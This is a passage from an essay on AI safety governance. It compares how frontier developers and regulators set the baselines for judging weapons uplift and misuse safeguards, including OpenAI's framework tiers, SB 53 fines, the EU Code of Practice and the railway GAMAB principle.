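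The exclusion leaves some hard cases. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, it is unclear whether the source is the website or the model. It is also debatable what counts as "similar form". The facts a weapons maker needs may be scattered over hundreds of papers, while a model can combine them into advice about one person's failed experiment. In Anthropic's planning trial, the control group could use the whole internet and still scored much lower than the groups with a model, which suggests that tailored advice helps more than the same facts spread across many sources.

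OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, has two baselines for weapons. The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but it doesn't specify a date for that comparison. The next tier covers models that meaningfully help novices compared with the tools of 2021. A model that offers no more than today's internet, but much more than the internet of 2021, could fit both tiers.

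The document also uses a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's safety policy, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The document's example is a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Unlike the law, the example doesn't mention serious injuries, so it would leave out an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway. OpenAI presents the figures as part of a wider definition, so it may still treat such an attack as covered.

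SB 53 may give companies a reason to keep their baselines vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators can check a company more easily against a precise baseline than against "existing tools" with no date.

According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect the model from theft. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download for free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to weaken its safeguards against misuse. The case for that would be weaker, since a novice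 may never download the open model.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but for the opposite purpose. Under the GAMAB principle, a new railway must be at least as safe as the state of the art, so every improvement raises the standard for the next railway. A rival-model clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They mention a closer parallel in biology, where another laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add fairly little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

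Some AI commitments resemble the transport rule. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with AI able to automate AI research can make a strong case that its risks are contained, it promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall protection. It also promises to delay its own models until it does. Anthropic further promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's measure that works much better and costs no more, though it won't necessarily delay its models to do so. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information for others to check.

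A rule like this is only as useful as the systems it starts from. Railways have long accident records, and regulators can point to existing lines that passengers and governments accept as safe. Nobody has that kind of record for AI models that could help make weapons, so "at least as safe as existing models" might mean very little. The total danger could also grow as more models are released, even if each new one were as safe as the last.
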